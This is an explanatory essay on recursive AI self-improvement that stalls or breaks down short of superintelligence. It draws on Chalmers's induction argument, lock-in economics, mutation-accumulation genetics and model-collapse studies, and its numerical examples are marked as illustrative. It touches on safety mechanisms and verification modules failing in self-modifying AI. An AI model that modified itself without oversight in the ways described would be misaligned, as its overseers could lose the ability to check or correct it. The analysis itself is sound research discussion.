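# Self-improving AI systems that stall or break down near superintelligence because of early, unnoticed errors

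## What does it mean for a self-improving system to fail just short of superintelligence?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better version of itself, and that version is better at building the next. Many writers on the future of AI expect this process, once it gets going, to end in superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. They call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". A fast takeoff would last days to months, and a slow one years or more. A less familiar possibility is that the process runs well for many rounds, then stops or falls apart just short of superintelligence because every later version inherited an early wrong choice or hidden fault.

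### The loop

Each round of self-improvement, called a generation, has three steps. The current system proposes a change, perhaps to its code, its learning algorithm or its training data. An evaluator then compares the changed version with the old one and decides which is better. The evaluator may be a test suite, a benchmark, another model, a proof checker or sometimes a human engineer. The version judged better is kept in full, including any parts the evaluator did not check, and it proposes the next change.

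Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls self-improvement recursive only if the system "gets better at getting better". A program that engineers a new and faster type of memory would qualify, but one that just buys more of the memory it already has would not, because it runs faster without getting better at improving itself. Yampolskiy knew of no working example at the time. As of 2026, AI companies give their own models a growing share of their coding and research, but people still do part of the work, much of it in testing. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebases, and that the time people spent reviewing this code had become the new bottleneck.

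### Good's argument and Chalmers's induction

The case for expecting superintelligence from such a loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In that passage, his only proviso was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and he did not allow for a design step that goes wrong without anyone noticing.

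The philosopher David Chalmers later laid out the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If every system can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, then intelligence grows at least δⁿ-fold after n generations, and by mathematical induction the series can reach any level of intelligence. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, the series needs log_δ 100 generations.

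If each generation of systems improves on the last by 10%, a figure chosen for illustration and not as a forecast, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. A line of systems that stops at generation 40 has completed four fifths of the steps but grown only about 45-fold, which is less than halfway to the target, though far above any human. In Chalmers's terms, a failure "just short" of superintelligence falls somewhere between AI+ and AI++.

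The induction assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his formal version, G measures some ability, and G′(x) is the highest level of G in any system that x can create. Under the thesis, whenever system a exceeds system b in G, G′(a)/G′(b) is at least G(a)/G(b). Since AI₀ created AI₁, G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). Since AI₁ is δ times better than AI₀, G′(AI₁) is at least δ times G′(AI₀), and hence at least δ times G(AI₁). So AI₁ can build an AI₂ that is better than itself by the same factor, and the step repeats.

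Chalmers doubts that this holds for all possible systems and continues indefinitely, so he weakens the claim. He requires only some property φ such that any system with φ can produce a better system that also has φ, for a limited number of generations, say a hundred. This is a sensible change, but an inherited error could still break the chain, because φ has to survive every handover. A silent error is a fault that does not lower measured performance when it enters, so it passes the tests. Such an error could remove φ at generation 5 while scores keep rising for another thirty generations through improvements that are easy to find even without φ.

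The thesis could also fail because of diminishing returns, which Chalmers regards as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10% increase leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, every generation is better than the last, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns are unlikely, because even small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. Prinz (2013) objected that, by the same induction, the singularity (Chalmers's word for the intelligence explosion) should already exist. If Prinz is right, at least one step in the chain is less automatic than it seems.

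Chalmers also qualifies his conclusion with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. Whether an inherited fault counts as a defeater seems to depend on where it is. If the fault is in the evaluator, the system can still design a better successor but rejects it, which looks like a defeater. If it is in the architecture, the system has lost the capacity itself, and the proportionality thesis is false for that line of descent. Chalmers concedes that the line between a blocked capacity and a missing one is blurry. He guesses that motivation, either ours or the machines', is the most likely thing to stop an intelligence explosion.

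### Plateau, loss of ability, breakdown

"Failure" covers at least three different outcomes, and it helps to picture them on the invented line of systems that has reached generation 40.

In a plateau, improvement stops or nearly stops for good. The system may still propose and test thousands of changes, but none of them is better than the current version, or the gains are too small to matter. The system keeps all the ability it had. One that was 45 times as capable as its creators would still be extraordinary, and its operators might take some time to agree that anything was wrong. They might also disagree about which scale to use. Chalmers points out that any measure of intelligence can be rescaled, for instance logarithmically, so a near stop on one scale can be modest growth on another, although a complete stop looks the same on every scale.

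A loss of ability is worse than a stall. It happens when the evaluator accepts versions that are worse than the ones they replace, so the system declines as it continues to modify itself. Some loss may be unavoidable even in a healthy process. Yampolskiy suspects that no one could build a system guaranteed never to become less intelligent, even temporarily, if the space of designs contains local maxima, which are designs that any small change would make worse. A decline therefore counts as a failure only if later versions do not recover from it.

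In a total breakdown, the new version either does not run or runs but cannot complete another round of self-improvement. This is the easiest of the three outcomes to notice, but also the hardest to recover from unless someone has kept an earlier version. A system can also experience more than one of these outcomes. For example, a system that has plateaued might try increasingly radical changes to start improving again and break down as a result.

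### Two plateaus that look alike

A stall by itself is not evidence of an error. Yampolskiy gives an example that involves no fault, in which a program that rewrites other programs to run faster is applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, with the gain falling to zero after a few more passes, for a total of roughly 24%. These figures are his guesses, not measurements, and he credits the example to Francis Heylighen (*Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, 2012). The program stops improving because each faster version applies the same rules in less time. It gains no new rules, and eventually the existing ones can't improve its code any further.

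Suppose, again as an illustration, that a second optimizer has a mistake in one rule, so that the rule never fires. It gains 12%, then 2%, then nothing. Its curve has the same shape as the first optimizer's, so anyone who sees only the curve will again conclude that the easy gains are used up. But the second optimizer would have improved further if the rule had been fixed before its first pass, whereas the first had no mistake to fix and would stop at the same point if run again.

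If a system plateaus because of an inherited error, a different line of descent from an earlier version would have gone further with the same resources and the same general method. If the cause is diminishing returns, every line that uses the method plateaus at about the same level. Both explanations can be true at once, since a method with low returns may itself be the early wrong choice.

Physical limits are easier to distinguish from this kind of failure, because they would be unlikely to stop a system just short of superintelligence. The speed of light, quantum noise and other physical constraints limit what any hardware can compute, but these limits are very high. Chalmers sees little reason to think human cognition is close to them, and Yampolskiy adds that a system that reached such a limit would still seem superintelligent to us.

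Some mathematical arguments would put the ceiling lower, and Yampolskiy reviews several. Matt Mahoney proves that a self-improving program's algorithmic complexity grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds of improvement, which would allow very little gain in knowledge. Jiří Wiedermann argues from computability theory that machines will solve the problems humans can solve, faster and more reliably, but are unlikely to go much beyond them. If either argument applies to real systems, a system could stall somewhere above human level without any hidden fault. Yampolskiy treats it as an open question whether such software is possible at all. The error-based explanation has to compete with these arguments and, above all, with ordinary diminishing returns.

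### Who raised the error-based version

Little has been written on this. An early related idea is John von Neumann's remark, published in 1966, that there is a critical size below which machines that build machines degenerate and above which the process can become explosive. Von Neumann was describing a loss of ability across generations, but he placed it among systems too simple to get started. Hugo de Garis described another part of the problem in 1990, which is that the top-level structures that govern a self-improving system have no higher module to judge changes to them.

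The better-known debates were about speed. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued over whether a self-improving AI would race ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky later distinguished three trajectories, which he called "fizzle", "combust" and "explode", by their rate of return on reinvested intelligence. A fizzle does end in a stall, but not because of a bug. Nick Bostrom's chapter on the kinetics of an intelligence explosion, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), also deals with how fast the process would go. In 2017 Kaj Sotala examined whether limits to prediction might hold AI back and concluded that AI could probably still improve substantially on human intelligence.

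In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), Yampolskiy called for safety mechanisms that would still work after thousands of generations without human interference. He warned that design errors multiply with complexity, perhaps exponentially, and that a single bug in a self-improving system would void every safety guarantee. He was concerned with danger to people and did not discuss a stall. In the 2015 paper, he adds that bugs that don't harm performance are very hard to detect and may accumulate over generations, like mutations in living things, until they reach a critical mass. He lists three possible results: the system malfunctions, it misjudges the quality of its future versions, or it breaks down completely. The first and last correspond to loss of ability and total breakdown. He does not list a plateau, but the second result can easily lead to one, since a system that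 can no longer recognize a better successor will not adopt it.

Yampolskiy gives the idea only a few lines, among a dozen other obstacles, and does not say when the critical mass would arrive. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who study global catastrophic risks, were more specific about timing in 2018. They argued that even a benevolent self-improving AI could suffer a catastrophic crash because the process is inherently unstable. They expected many systems to fail during radical redesigns while still "young", a stage that begins at about human level. They were thinking mainly of a system under threat that rushes through risky changes to its own core. The claim that an early mistake has no effect for dozens of generations and then causes failure near the end is more specific than Yampolskiy's or theirs, so it needs its own argument.

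## How can an early choice lead to a dead end that shows only later?

An early choice can help a system for many generations and then stop its progress, even if no step contains a bug. This can happen to any system that adopts whatever scores best now. If the design that scores best early on can only improve so far, the system will still adopt it, build later components on top of it, and reach that limit long after making the choice. Such a design is a dead end, a line of development that improves at first but cannot reach the target, however much the system refines it.

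### Two designs with different ceilings

Suppose a system must choose between two basic designs for its successors, and superintelligence is set at an ability of 100. Both designs start at 0. In each generation, design A closes 20% of its remaining distance to a ceiling of 90, while design B closes 5% of its remaining distance to a ceiling of 200. After n generations, A has ability 90(1 − 0.8ⁿ) and B has ability 200(1 − 0.95ⁿ). The numbers are illustrative.

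| Generation | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.00 | 10.00 |
| 4 | 53.14 | 37.10 |
| 10 | 80.34 | 80.25 |
| 11 | 82.27 | 86.24 |
| 14 | 86.04 | 102.47 |
| 20 | 88.96 | 128.30 |

A is ahead through generation 10, though by then its lead is less than a tenth of a point. B leads from generation 11 and passes 100 at generation 14, while A never exceeds 90.

An evaluator that compares current ability will choose A ten times in a row, and its measurements will be right every time. But it measures how good a design is now, and the system should be choosing by how good the design can become. An evaluator that compared gains would choose B from generation 5, when B gains 8.1 points and A gains 7.4. But someone would have to keep developing B for that long, and a system that develops only the current leader drops B after generation 1, when A leads 18 to 10, so it never measures B's later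 gains. Nothing goes visibly wrong on A's own curve. The gains shrink from 18 points in the first generation to 2.4 in the tenth and about 0.3 in the twentieth, which is also what ordinary diminishing returns look like.

### What switching costs

At generation 20, the system has an ability of 89, while a first version of B would have an ability of 10. If none of the work on A carries over, the system must accept eleven versions in a row that are worse than its current one before the twelfth, at 92, beats it. An evaluator that rejects every decline would reject the first version of B and end the attempt. Even if enough work carries over to start B at its generation-5 level of 45, the system must accept seven worse versions in a row.

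How much of its work a system can keep when it reverses an early choice depends on what it has built since. Suppose A and B are two formats for storing knowledge. By generation 20, the planner, the training data, the test suite and the tools for self-modification may all assume format A. Each was a sensible addition at the time. But if the system now changes only the storage format or only the planner, the planner can't read the stored knowledge, so either change looks like damage when the evaluator tests it alone. The system is now at a local maximum, even though a better design exists.

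### Rugged landscapes

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman studied how interdependence creates such traps. Biologists often picture all possible designs as a landscape in which neighbouring designs differ in one part and each design's height is its fitness. In Kauffman's NK model, from the late 1980s, a design has N parts, and each part's contribution to fitness depends on K others. If K is zero, the system can improve each part separately, and the landscape has a single peak that any series of improvements will eventually reach.

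If K is N − 1, changing any part alters the contribution of every part, so the heights of neighbouring designs are unrelated. If each part comes in two versions, a design has N neighbours and a 1/(N + 1) chance of being higher than all of them, so the expected number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(N + 1). For ten parts, that means about 93 peaks on average among 1,024 designs. Only one of these peaks is the best design, but a system that accepts only improvements stops at the first peak it reaches.

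Kauffman was modelling genes. Software probably falls between these extremes, since engineers divide programs into modules largely to keep K low. But K can also rise as a system grows. A component that two others depended on at generation 2 may have hundreds depending on it by generation 20. In that case, the design was not a peak when the system chose it, but became one because of what the system built on it.

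### Lock-in in markets

Economists have found a similar pattern in the adoption of new technologies. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models buyers who choose one after another between two technologies that both improve with use. Each buyer takes whichever is better at the time. If all the buyers have the same preferences and A starts out better, the first buyer chooses A, which improves it, so every later buyer chooses A too. If B would have improved faster with use, the buyers might have done better in total by choosing B from the start.

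*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) extends the argument with a table of payoffs for two technologies much like the two designs above. Technology A yields 10 to its first adopter and one more for every ten adoptions, so it yields 19 after ninety. B starts at 4 but gains three for every ten, reaching 31. The payoffs would be equal after thirty adoptions of each. Everyone chooses A, however, because each new adopter compares A's payoff, which is already higher and keeps growing, with B's, which stays at 4. If payoffs stay constant within each group of ten, a hundred adopters of A receive 1,450 in total, whereas a hundred adopters of B would have received 1,750.

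In another version of the model, half the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. The lead passes back and forth until one technology is so far ahead that even buyers with the opposite preference choose it. Every later buyer then chooses it too, but no one could have predicted which technology it would be. Something similar might happen in a self-improving system if the order in which it generates changes is partly random. Two runs of the same starting program could then stall at different levels of capability.

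The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) calls a sequence of changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the final outcome. Christopher Sholes arrived at a layout close to QWERTY while trying to stop the type bars of his typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival machines with no type bars to jam were appearing. But touch typing, introduced late in that decade, was designed for QWERTY from the start. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY even as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

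David gives three reasons the keyboard layout became locked in. A keyboard is useful only with typists who know it (technical interrelatedness), a typing system gets cheaper as more people adopt it (economies of scale), and typists can't easily unlearn a layout (quasi-irreversible investment). All three could apply to a self-improving system, since its components depend on one another, the design that gets the most work improves the most, and rewriting or retraining is expensive. David also notes that manufacturers adapted machines to typists because converting typists was becoming more expensive and converting machines cheaper. For the same reason, a self-improving system might adapt each new component to an old one that is hard to change, which would make the old one even harder to remove.

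A case from engineering is closer to the choice between A and B. Puffert's *Path Dependence* recounts Robin Cowan's argument that the light-water nuclear reactor, adapted from submarine power plants, was rushed into civilian use for political reasons during the Cold War. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the rational choice for each new plant. Cowan believed that other designs might have turned out better with the same amount of development. This is hard to check without doing that development, and a system that dropped B at generation 1 would have the same difficulty.

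### Is costly lock-in rare?

Liebowitz and Margolis, the main critics of these claims, distinguish three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, it turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people took the worse path even though a better one was feasible and someone knew enough to choose it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but doubt that the third is.

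They apply this to Arthur's table. If adopters knew the whole table and expected more than thirty adoptions, they would all choose B. Even if only one person knew it, that person could buy the rights to B, subsidize the first adopters and recover the money later. The owner of A could also offer subsidies, but the owner of B could afford larger ones because B creates more wealth in the end. Third-degree lock-in therefore requires someone who could make the right choice but fails to profit from it.

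The historical examples are also less convincing than they once were. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis traced the most dramatic claims for the rival Dvorak keyboard to dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Kay (2013) goes further in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, concluding that QWERTY was a highly efficient solution to the technical problems of its day.

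Puffert's strongest example of the opposite is Britain's small coal wagons. He cites Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. The small wagons nevertheless remained in use until the government nationalized the railways and mines after the Second World War. Many belonged to the mines, which had legal rights to compensation, and the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the wagons.

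A self-improving system would mostly avoid the coal-wagon problem because it doesn't have to persuade many separate owners to switch together, so lock-in should be less likely for that reason than in a market. But nobody has a payoff table for designs that haven't been built, so a system that chooses A at generation 1 is making a second-degree mistake, the kind that Liebowitz and Margolis consider common.

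Their objection is stronger against the claim that the system would stay with A. If it knew both curves at generation 20, it would surely accept eleven worse versions to get past 100. It would stay only if it didn't know B's curve or if its rules forbade accepting a worse version, even temporarily. The economic examples don't settle whether either condition would hold for a system. They also don't involve a hard ceiling, since a keyboard that is 10% slower still does its job, whereas A never reaches 100.

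### Predicting the ceiling

In the example, a system could choose correctly after two generations each of A and B if the shape of the curves were known. If each gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before, the ceiling equals the first gain divided by 1 − r. A's first two gains are 18 and 14.4, which gives r = 0.8 and a ceiling of 90. B's are 10 and 9.5, which gives r = 0.95 and a ceiling of 200.

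However, small measurement errors can change the estimate a lot, especially for the slow starter. If the system measures B's second gain as 9 when it is really 9.5, the estimated ceiling falls to 100, and B no longer appears to go beyond superintelligence. If it measures the gain as 10, B appears to have no ceiling at all. A half-point error in A's second gain would put A's estimated ceiling anywhere from 79 to 105, so A might also look like a route to superintelligence. Real curves may also change shape, which would make the estimate misleading even if the early measurements were perfect.

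Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives a more general reason to doubt a system's foresight. He models an intelligent system as a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior (the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees any data) and updates it with evidence. The agent can compute its updates more accurately or faster, or collect better data, but it can't improve its prior by thought alone. This is partly true by definition, since anything the agent learns from data no longer counts as its prior. Still, it suggests that a system's estimates of how well untried designs will work depend on inherited assumptions until it builds and tests some of those designs.

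Benthall's argument also suggests that the choice between A and B might not matter. No design can improve on a perfectly accurate update or run faster than its hardware allows. If limits like these stop every design at about 90, then B cannot reach 200 and the system loses nothing by choosing A.

Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion from a much more optimistic starting point. In his "RSI Convergence Theory", all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence end up with the same architecture, wherever they began. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will reach it by different routes and then shrink their code to gain speed, until each finds the smallest program with that level of ability. An early wrong choice would then delay the result but not change it. But this assumes that every system reaches the limit, and a system in a dead end never does.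 Yampolskiy also says that systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit.

### Keeping several lines alive

A system that can't predict how far each design can improve can hedge by developing more than one. Arthur suggested a similar approach for markets, where a central authority could pay to explore promising but less popular technologies. Hedging should be easier with software than with railways. Yampolskiy lists instant copying and easily edited source code among the advantages of AI systems, so a system could rebuild a copy of itself around B while the original continues with A.

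The system would have to keep developing B while it trails A, though. B falls furthest behind at generation 4, when it trails by 16 points. A rule that drops any line more than 15 points behind the leader would discard it at generation 3. Storing a copy of B isn't enough. If the system saves B at generation 1 and refines only A, B still has an ability of 10 when A reaches 89. Some experimental agents keep archives of old versions, and others have persisted with failing lines, but an archive helps only if the system keeps developing the versions in it.

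Neglecting a design also leaves its merits uncertain. Liebowitz and Margolis describe another model by Cowan, in which every trial of a technology both improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. The option that people try less often stays worse and more uncertain. A system that divides its effort between A and B avoids this, but makes slower progress on whichever design turns out to be better.

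### Many directions of improvement

It is also possible that traps are rare, because a complex system can change in so many ways that at least one is nearly always an improvement. The best evidence comes from training neural networks, which involves adjusting many numerical parameters to reduce error. In this setting, a trap is a local minimum, a point from which every small adjustment increases the error.

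*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argues that local minima are very rare except where the error is already close to its lowest possible value. A flat point on the error surface is a minimum only if the surface curves upward in every direction. If each of N directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance that all of them curve up would be 1 in 2ᴺ, or about one in a million for N = 20. Nearly all flat points would then be saddle points, where the surface curves up in some directions and down in others, so moving in a downward-curving direction would still reduce the error.

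*Charged Point Normalization* (2016) cautions that this simple count isn't conclusive, because no one knows how the directions depend on one another. Dauphin and colleagues rely on a stronger result, which Bray and Dean derived in 2007 for random error surfaces. It shows that the higher the error at a flat point, the larger the share of directions that curve down, with exceptions becoming exponentially rare as N grows. Dauphin and colleagues found the same relationship in a small network trained on two standard image sets.

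If whole designs behaved like this, a system at 89 could almost always improve with some small change. It might still appear stuck for a long time, because the flat regions around saddle points slow learning and can easily be mistaken for local minima. Dauphin and colleagues cite earlier work on simple networks in which the error stays high for a while and then drops abruptly. A plateau like that would end if the system kept going.

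The result probably doesn't carry over to the choice between A and B. It compares a network's local minima with the lowest error that the same network can reach. For design A, the equivalent of that lowest error is an ability of 90. A system could tune A perfectly and still stop at 90, because B is a different design with a different error surface.

The result also depends on parameters that can change by tiny amounts, and a storage format can't change that way. Training can calculate the slope in every direction at once, while a system that redesigns itself usually has to build and test each candidate. If, for example, one possible change in a million were an improvement and the system tested a thousand changes per generation, it would take a thousand generations on average to find one. Until then, the system would be hard to distinguish from one with no improvements available.

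A capable system might be able to switch storage formats gradually. It could write a translator between the two formats, run both side by side and move its components over one at a time, much as engineers replace old software without shutting it down. But the translator would first have to pass the system's evaluator, and a translator slows the system down before it brings any benefit.

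## How do unnoticed errors build up from one generation to the next?

A self-improving system could choose the right design and still fail if small faults accumulate faster than it repairs them. Each generation inherits the silent errors of the one before and adds its own. A generation's error load is the number of silent errors it contains. Yampolskiy compared such errors to mutations but did not calculate how they accumulate. Biologists have done this for living things, and part of their arithmetic also applies to software.

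### Two results from genetics

In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller described how harmful mutations accumulate in organisms that reproduce without sex. Offspring inherit all of their parent's mutations and may acquire new ones. Once the last mutation-free line dies out, the population can't get it back except through a rare reverse mutation. The best individuals then carry one mutation, and later two. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet because a ratchet turns only one way. Sexual reproduction can stop it, since two parents with different mutations can have a child with neither.

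In 1978, John Haigh calculated that if each offspring receives U new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces fitness by a fraction s, a large population settles at an average load of U/s mutations, and a share e^(−U/s) of its members carries none. If, for illustration, U = 1 and s = 0.1, the average load is ten and only about one individual in 22,000 has no mutations. A population of 10,000 would more often than not contain no such individual, so every member would carry at least one mutation and the ratchet would have turned.

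A self-improving system seems more prone to accumulating errors than the population in Haigh's model, for two reasons. Natural selection removes mutations that reduce fitness, but a silent error passes the evaluator's tests, so nothing selects against it (s = 0 in Haigh's model). The system may also keep only one current version, whereas a species has thousands of individuals.

The chemist Manfred Eigen found a related limit in 1971. Suppose that each letter of a genetic sequence is miscopied with probability ε, and that the best sequence reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants. Selection can preserve the best sequence only if it is shorter than about (ln σ)/ε letters. With an error rate of one in a thousand and σ = 10, again as an illustration, the limit is about 2,300 letters. Beyond this error threshold, mutants crowd out the original and its information is lost. Raising σ to 100 only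 doubles the limit, whereas preserving a sequence ten times as long at the same σ requires a tenth of the error rate. If something similar holds for software, a system that grows more complex has to make fewer mistakes per component to avoid degrading.

### Where software differs from a genome

The analogy fails in several places, mostly in the system's favour. A computer can copy a program exactly, so copying alone adds no errors. New errors come from changes, and a system that stopped changing itself would stop accumulating them, though it would also stop improving. Engineers can store every generation, so the last clean version need not be lost as it is in Muller's ratchet, provided someone can tell which version is clean. They can also repair faults deliberately, whereas a species has to wait for a lucky mutation. A programmer who finds one instance of a bug can search for the same mistake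 elsewhere and fix it there too.

Yampolskiy expects successive generations to replace most of the system's source code, which would also remove any errors in the replaced code. However, he asks whether some parts, such as the encoded goals and the module that verifies changes, must stay the same. He likens these to stretches of DNA that have stayed almost unchanged across many species. An error in such a part would survive every rewrite. The longest-lasting unnoticed errors might therefore be in the code that verifies new versions, where they would do the most damage.

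### A simple model of error load

The balance between new errors and repairs is easy to put into numbers, all of them invented for illustration and not a forecast. Let Lₙ be the error load in generation n. Each generation adds u silent errors and removes a share d of those it inherited, so

Lₙ = (1 − d)Lₙ₋₁ + u.

The load stops growing at u/d, where each generation removes as many errors as it adds. This is Haigh's U/s with repair in place of natural selection. If a system starts with no errors, its load after n generations is Lₙ = (u/d)(1 − (1 − d)ⁿ).

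Suppose the evaluator works properly until the load reaches 40 and then begins to misjudge new versions. The table compares three systems that each add five errors in the first generation.

| Generation | d = 0.1, u stays at 5 | d = 0.2, u stays at 5 | d = 0.2, u grows 5% a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 32.6 | 22.3 | 30.4 |
| 15 | 39.7 | 24.1 | 40.9 |
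| 16 | 40.7 | 24.3 | 43.1 |
| 20 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 52.8 |

The first system's load rises toward 50 and crosses 40 at generation 16. The second system repairs twice as large a share of its errors, so its load levels off at 25 and its evaluator keeps working. The third repairs the same share as the second, but each generation adds 5% more errors than the last because the system is becoming more complex. Its load crosses 40 at generation 15, one generation before the first system's.

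Near the limit, a small difference in d can determine whether a system fails. If u stays at 5, a system that removes 12.5% of its errors each generation approaches a load of 40 but never reaches it, while one that removes 12% passes 40 at generation 26. The people running either system would not know which one they had, because measuring d requires knowing how many errors the repairs missed. Repairs can also introduce errors. If the second system removes 20% of its errors each generation, but four in every ten repairs create a new silent error, its net removal rate is 12% and it still fails at generation 26.

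Once u grows, no fixed repair rate is enough. A system that removed half its inherited errors every generation would cross 40 errors at generation 31. Even one that removed all of them would cross 40 at generation 44, since by then a single generation would add more than 40 new errors. To stay safe, the system must get better at avoiding errors, or at catching them before they enter, as fast as its complexity produces them. A system that becomes a better programmer should also become better at finding bugs, so there is no general reason to expect complexity to add errors faster than the system learns to prevent them.

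The fixed limit of 40 is the weakest assumption. A larger system might tolerate more errors, as a large company can survive more mistakes than a small one. If the limit also grew 5% a generation, the third system's load would never exceed 53% of it. But errors that build on each other, as Yampolskiy suggests, could make the limit matter more. Ten errors form 45 pairs and forty form 780, so a load four times as large has about seventeen times as many chances for two errors to interact, which is one reason a breakdown might come late.

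### Models trained on their own output

Nobody has measured u or d in a real self-improving system. The closest evidence comes from language models trained on text that earlier models wrote. A self-improving system that produces its successor's training data can pass on faults in the same way, without copying any code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) notes that this kind of damage would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

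Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the degradation of models trained on earlier models' outputs model collapse. Its main cause is that every training set is a finite sample. If a pattern makes up one in a thousand of a model's outputs, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing it. A successor that learns such a sample perfectly will never produce the pattern, and neither will any later model trained only on its outputs, so losses accumulate much as harmful mutations do in Muller's ratchet. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting where each generation learns only from a fixed-size sample of the previous one's output, the process ends with a model that produces the same output every time. Errors from models too simple to represent their data, and from imperfect training procedures,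 can speed up or slow down the collapse.

Rare patterns disappear first, so early collapse may hardly affect an average score. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a theoretical model of repeated learning in which the regular, rule-like part of a dataset needs far fewer examples than the rest to persist across generations. A system that learned mainly from its predecessors might therefore keep its general rules and lose the exceptions, and an evaluator would notice the loss only if the tests included those exceptions.

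In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a standard set of real text. They then split that text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model predict the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation on those predictions. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text lowered the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later models trained only on their predecessors' predictions, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the increase was minor. Later generations also produced some text that the original model would almost never have produced.

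This experiment shows that models inherit errors and that the errors accumulate, but anyone who tested the models on real text would have seen the perplexity rise. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic training data, cites evidence that as language models train on their own output, their factual accuracy declines without a matching decline in fluency. An evaluation based mainly on fluency rather than perplexity could miss this loss for several generations.

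### Keeping the original data

In most experiments that produced collapse, each generation's output replaced the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested adding the new data to the old instead. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories, starting each generation from scratch. When each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, error rose with every generation. When it learned from all the stories so far, including the originals, error stayed level or fell at every model size.

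They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 units. If data accumulate, generation i adds at most about 1/i² units, because the new data are a shrinking part of the whole, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Part of this benefit comes from keeping the old data, not just from having more data. When the training set grew equally fast but contained only the latest model's output, generation i added about 1/i units, so the total was about 5 after 100 generations and kept rising slowly. In the error-load model, keeping the old data doesn't repair errors but makes u shrink over time, which works just as well.

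Image models did less well. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained one type on 200,000 photographs of faces and found that error still rose when they added new data to the old, though much more slowly than when they replaced the old data. The later models still produced varied faces, but apparently without glasses or other accessories. Losing a rare detail like this is closer to an unnoticed error than the language models' garbled stories were.

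According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), Barzilai and Shamir showed in 2025 that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical regularity conditions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough and that more is needed than earlier work implied. For diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an example that stayed stable when 90% of each generation's data were fresh and real. A system that has surpassed human abilities may not have that much real data, at least for its most advanced skills.

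Restarting each generation from a clean model doesn't remove the problem, because the synthetic data still carries the damage forward. *SIGMA* (2026) describes an experiment in which every generation began from the same original language model and only the synthetic data changed. The variety of the outputs, by the paper's measure, still shrank slowly but steadily over 50 generations.

*Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the result most relevant to a plateau, a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues. They showed that, in a theoretical model of learning, making as little as 0.1% of the training data synthetic can stop additional data from improving performance. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reach a seemingly contradictory conclusion because they use a different standard, counting collapse as avoided if error stays below some fixed level. A model can meet that standard and still stop improving, which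 would not be a disaster for most products but would be a failure for a system meant to reach superintelligence.

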